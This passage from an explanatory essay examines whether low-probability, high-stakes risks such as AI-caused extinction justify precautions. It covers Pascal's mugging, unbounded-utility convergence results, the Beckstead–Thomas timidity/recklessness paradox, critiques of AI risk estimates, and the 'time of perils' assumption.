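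A better reply is that the probability needed to justify a precaution depends on how much we would lose by taking it. We would lose far more by abandoning a technology than by inspecting it, so abandoning it requires a much higher probability of catastrophe. A precaution can also create dangers of its own. If it lowers one risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raises another by 0.2, the high stakes are a reason not to take it.

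### Pascal's mugging

Extreme stakes still pose a problem. As L grows, C / (rL) approaches zero, so a large enough loss seems to justify any precaution at any probability. Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless given five dollars.

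*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. The expected value of the offer is therefore 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

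A simplicity penalty can deal with this version. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says he would give a stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, which makes the promise worth less than one day. But the mugger can promise a bigger number. A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and a very short program can define it. Suppose the mugger's whole story, including a promise to save a googolplex lives, takes 1,000 bits. The penalty is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Multiplying a googolplex by this reduces its exponent only from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ − 301.

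The same problem can arise without anyone making threats. Suppose there is one hypothesis of each length, and the hypothesis of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ and predicts 3ᵏ happy days. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but the expected number of happy days is 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 and so on, which grows without limit.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that this happens for a wide class of priors that includes those of Solomonoff's type. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The proof concerns an agent whose utilities a computer can calculate and have no upper or lower limit:

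1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. A computable rule, such as 2 to the power of minus the length, sets a minimum for each of these probabilities.
2. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function stays above B(n) for good, because B(n) overtakes each of them infinitely often.
3. For every n, some hypothesis fits the observations so far and promises a gain or loss of at least B(n).
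4. The minimum probabilities shrink at a computable rate, so B(n) outgrows them infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability and a utility whose product is at least 1 in size.

An infinite sum of terms of that size does not converge, so the expected utility of any action the agent has not yet tried is undefined. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on what it will perceive. If that utility has no upper or lower bound, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between any two policies. Simplicity penalties keep the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, but they do not limit the products of probabilities and stakes.

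### Three answers and what each costs

De Blanc's simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, one that stays within fixed limits. For example, someone could value saving N lives at N / (N + 10 billion), which is always less than 1. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving however many people the mugger promises is then never worth more than saving a millionth of a life for certain.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that every remedy has a drawback. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives her 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by a thousandth of its previous value. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is for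 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is less than 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it ranks her final ticket above her first. They call it timid if it counts some swap as no improvement, even though the swap adds only a tiny risk and the possible gain is as large as anyone likes. A theory that is neither must count every swap as an improvement and yet rank the last ticket no higher than the first.

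Bounded utility is timid. More strangely, it implies that if distant galaxies already contain enough happy people, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people on Earth adds almost nothing, because total value is close to its limit. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit especially implausible for bad outcomes, since additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as the total grows.

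The second answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in so many slightly different ways that each has a probability below the cut-off, just as each exact sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely improbable. They repair the rule by discounting only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, but this version is still timid.

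Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off also leads to bad decisions when many people each contribute a little. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a person who gives $1,000 has about one chance in 400 billion of making the difference. Donors who applied a cut-off of one in a million would each decide not to give. Yet the programme would save at least five million lives worldwide on average, at about $80,000 each.

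Hanson suggested a third answer, which is to lower the prior of any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others. Few people can decide the fate of X people, so the probability of being one of them should fall roughly in proportion to X. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number, and the value of his offer depends only on his evidence.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes the drawback of assigning such a low prior. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who initially gave him one chance in a googolplex of being able to save a googolplex people must still refuse to believe him, because a brain malfunction will always be a more probable explanation. They would also have to reject a simple and well-tested law of physics if it implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants. Yudkowsky is unhappy with this but sees no better candidate than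 a penalty for influence combined with one for complexity. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a later defence of very low priors for such claims, acknowledges that these priors would still permit some long-shot gambles.

### Why a 1% risk is different

A 1% risk of extinction would still be a serious concern under each of the three answers. With the bounded utility function above, a 1% chance of saving eight billion people is worth as much as saving about 45 million for certain, compared with 80 million if every life counts equally. A 1% risk is also 10,000 times higher than a cut-off of one in a million. The penalty for influence applies to claims that one person can decide everyone's fate, not to the claim that AI may kill everyone. Even someone who claimed to control the fate of eight billion people would need only about 33 bits of evidence to overcome the penalty.

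Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low. He points out that high stakes do not make a probability low. A 1% chance is a hundred trillion times as large as the one in 10 quadrillion chance that Bostrom's mugger would keep his promise.

The comparison to Pascal's mugging is fair for some arguments about extinction. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act will change humanity's future. A fundraiser who admits that a project has almost no chance of success, but multiplies that chance by trillions of future people, makes the same kind of argument. However, the figure of $80,000 per life for Shulman and Thornley's programme excludes future people.

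### Estimates too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone has grounds for a figure such as 1%. They consider three ways to justify one. Insurers use records of similar cases, but nothing similar to extinction through AI has happened. Astronomers combine records with theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests. No such theory exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records, and a quarter of the second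 group gave a figure close to zero.

A forecaster's record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability and report it, except that the second never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the probability of rare disasters by a factor of thousands without anyone being able to tell from their record.

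This is a strong objection to basing expensive policies on one number. Suppose a measure costs $5 trillion and would remove a tenth of the risk. Its threshold is about 1.5%, between the two medians, so the decision depends on which group one believes. But a $10 billion measure that removes a hundredth of the risk has a threshold of 0.03%. Both medians are more than ten times that, so someone can support it without knowing which group is right.

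Lacking a reliable estimate is also different from having a low one. A government that rejects the $10 billion measure because nobody knows the risk acts as if the risk were below 0.03%, unless it doubts that the measure works. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if the estimates are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in that judgment either.

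They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, while Price places it on people who dismiss a warning. These views are compatible if the first applies to costly or coercive measures and the second to investigation and cheap precautions. Another reader argues that companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want this, so it is hard to say how large the risk would be without precautions, or what fraction of it a new measure of either kind would remove.

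### The assumptions behind astronomical stakes

Some writers put L far above the value of everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley set out the usual argument: the expected future population is enormous, those lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. The philosopher David Thorstad, who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, objects that stakes this large depend on their own chain of assumptions, including that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the present danger.

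A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and each century that humanity survives has a value of v. Surviving this century is then worth 5v on average, including the centuries that follow. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v. The gain is the same at any level of risk, as long as the risk is constant across centuries, because a higher risk makes a one-tenth cut larger but shortens the expected future in proportion.

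If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v, and the same cut gains 20v, or 200 times as much. The stakes are therefore astronomical only if risk later falls, as in the "time of perils" hypothesis. Someone who gives this hypothesis a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk, gets an average gain of about 2.1v. At 1% the gain is about 0.3v. Thorstad's objection can thus greatly lower the stakes, but the size of the reduction depends on how improbable the hypothesis is, and critics have to defend the probability they give it.

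The objection does not affect the $3.3 quadrillion figure, which covers only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley avoid the argument from future generations because many people reject its moral premise and because it would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. Without that argument, a one in a trillion risk of extinction justifies spending only about $3,300 to protect every living American, while a 1% risk still justifies spending up to $3.3 trillion to reduce it by a tenth.
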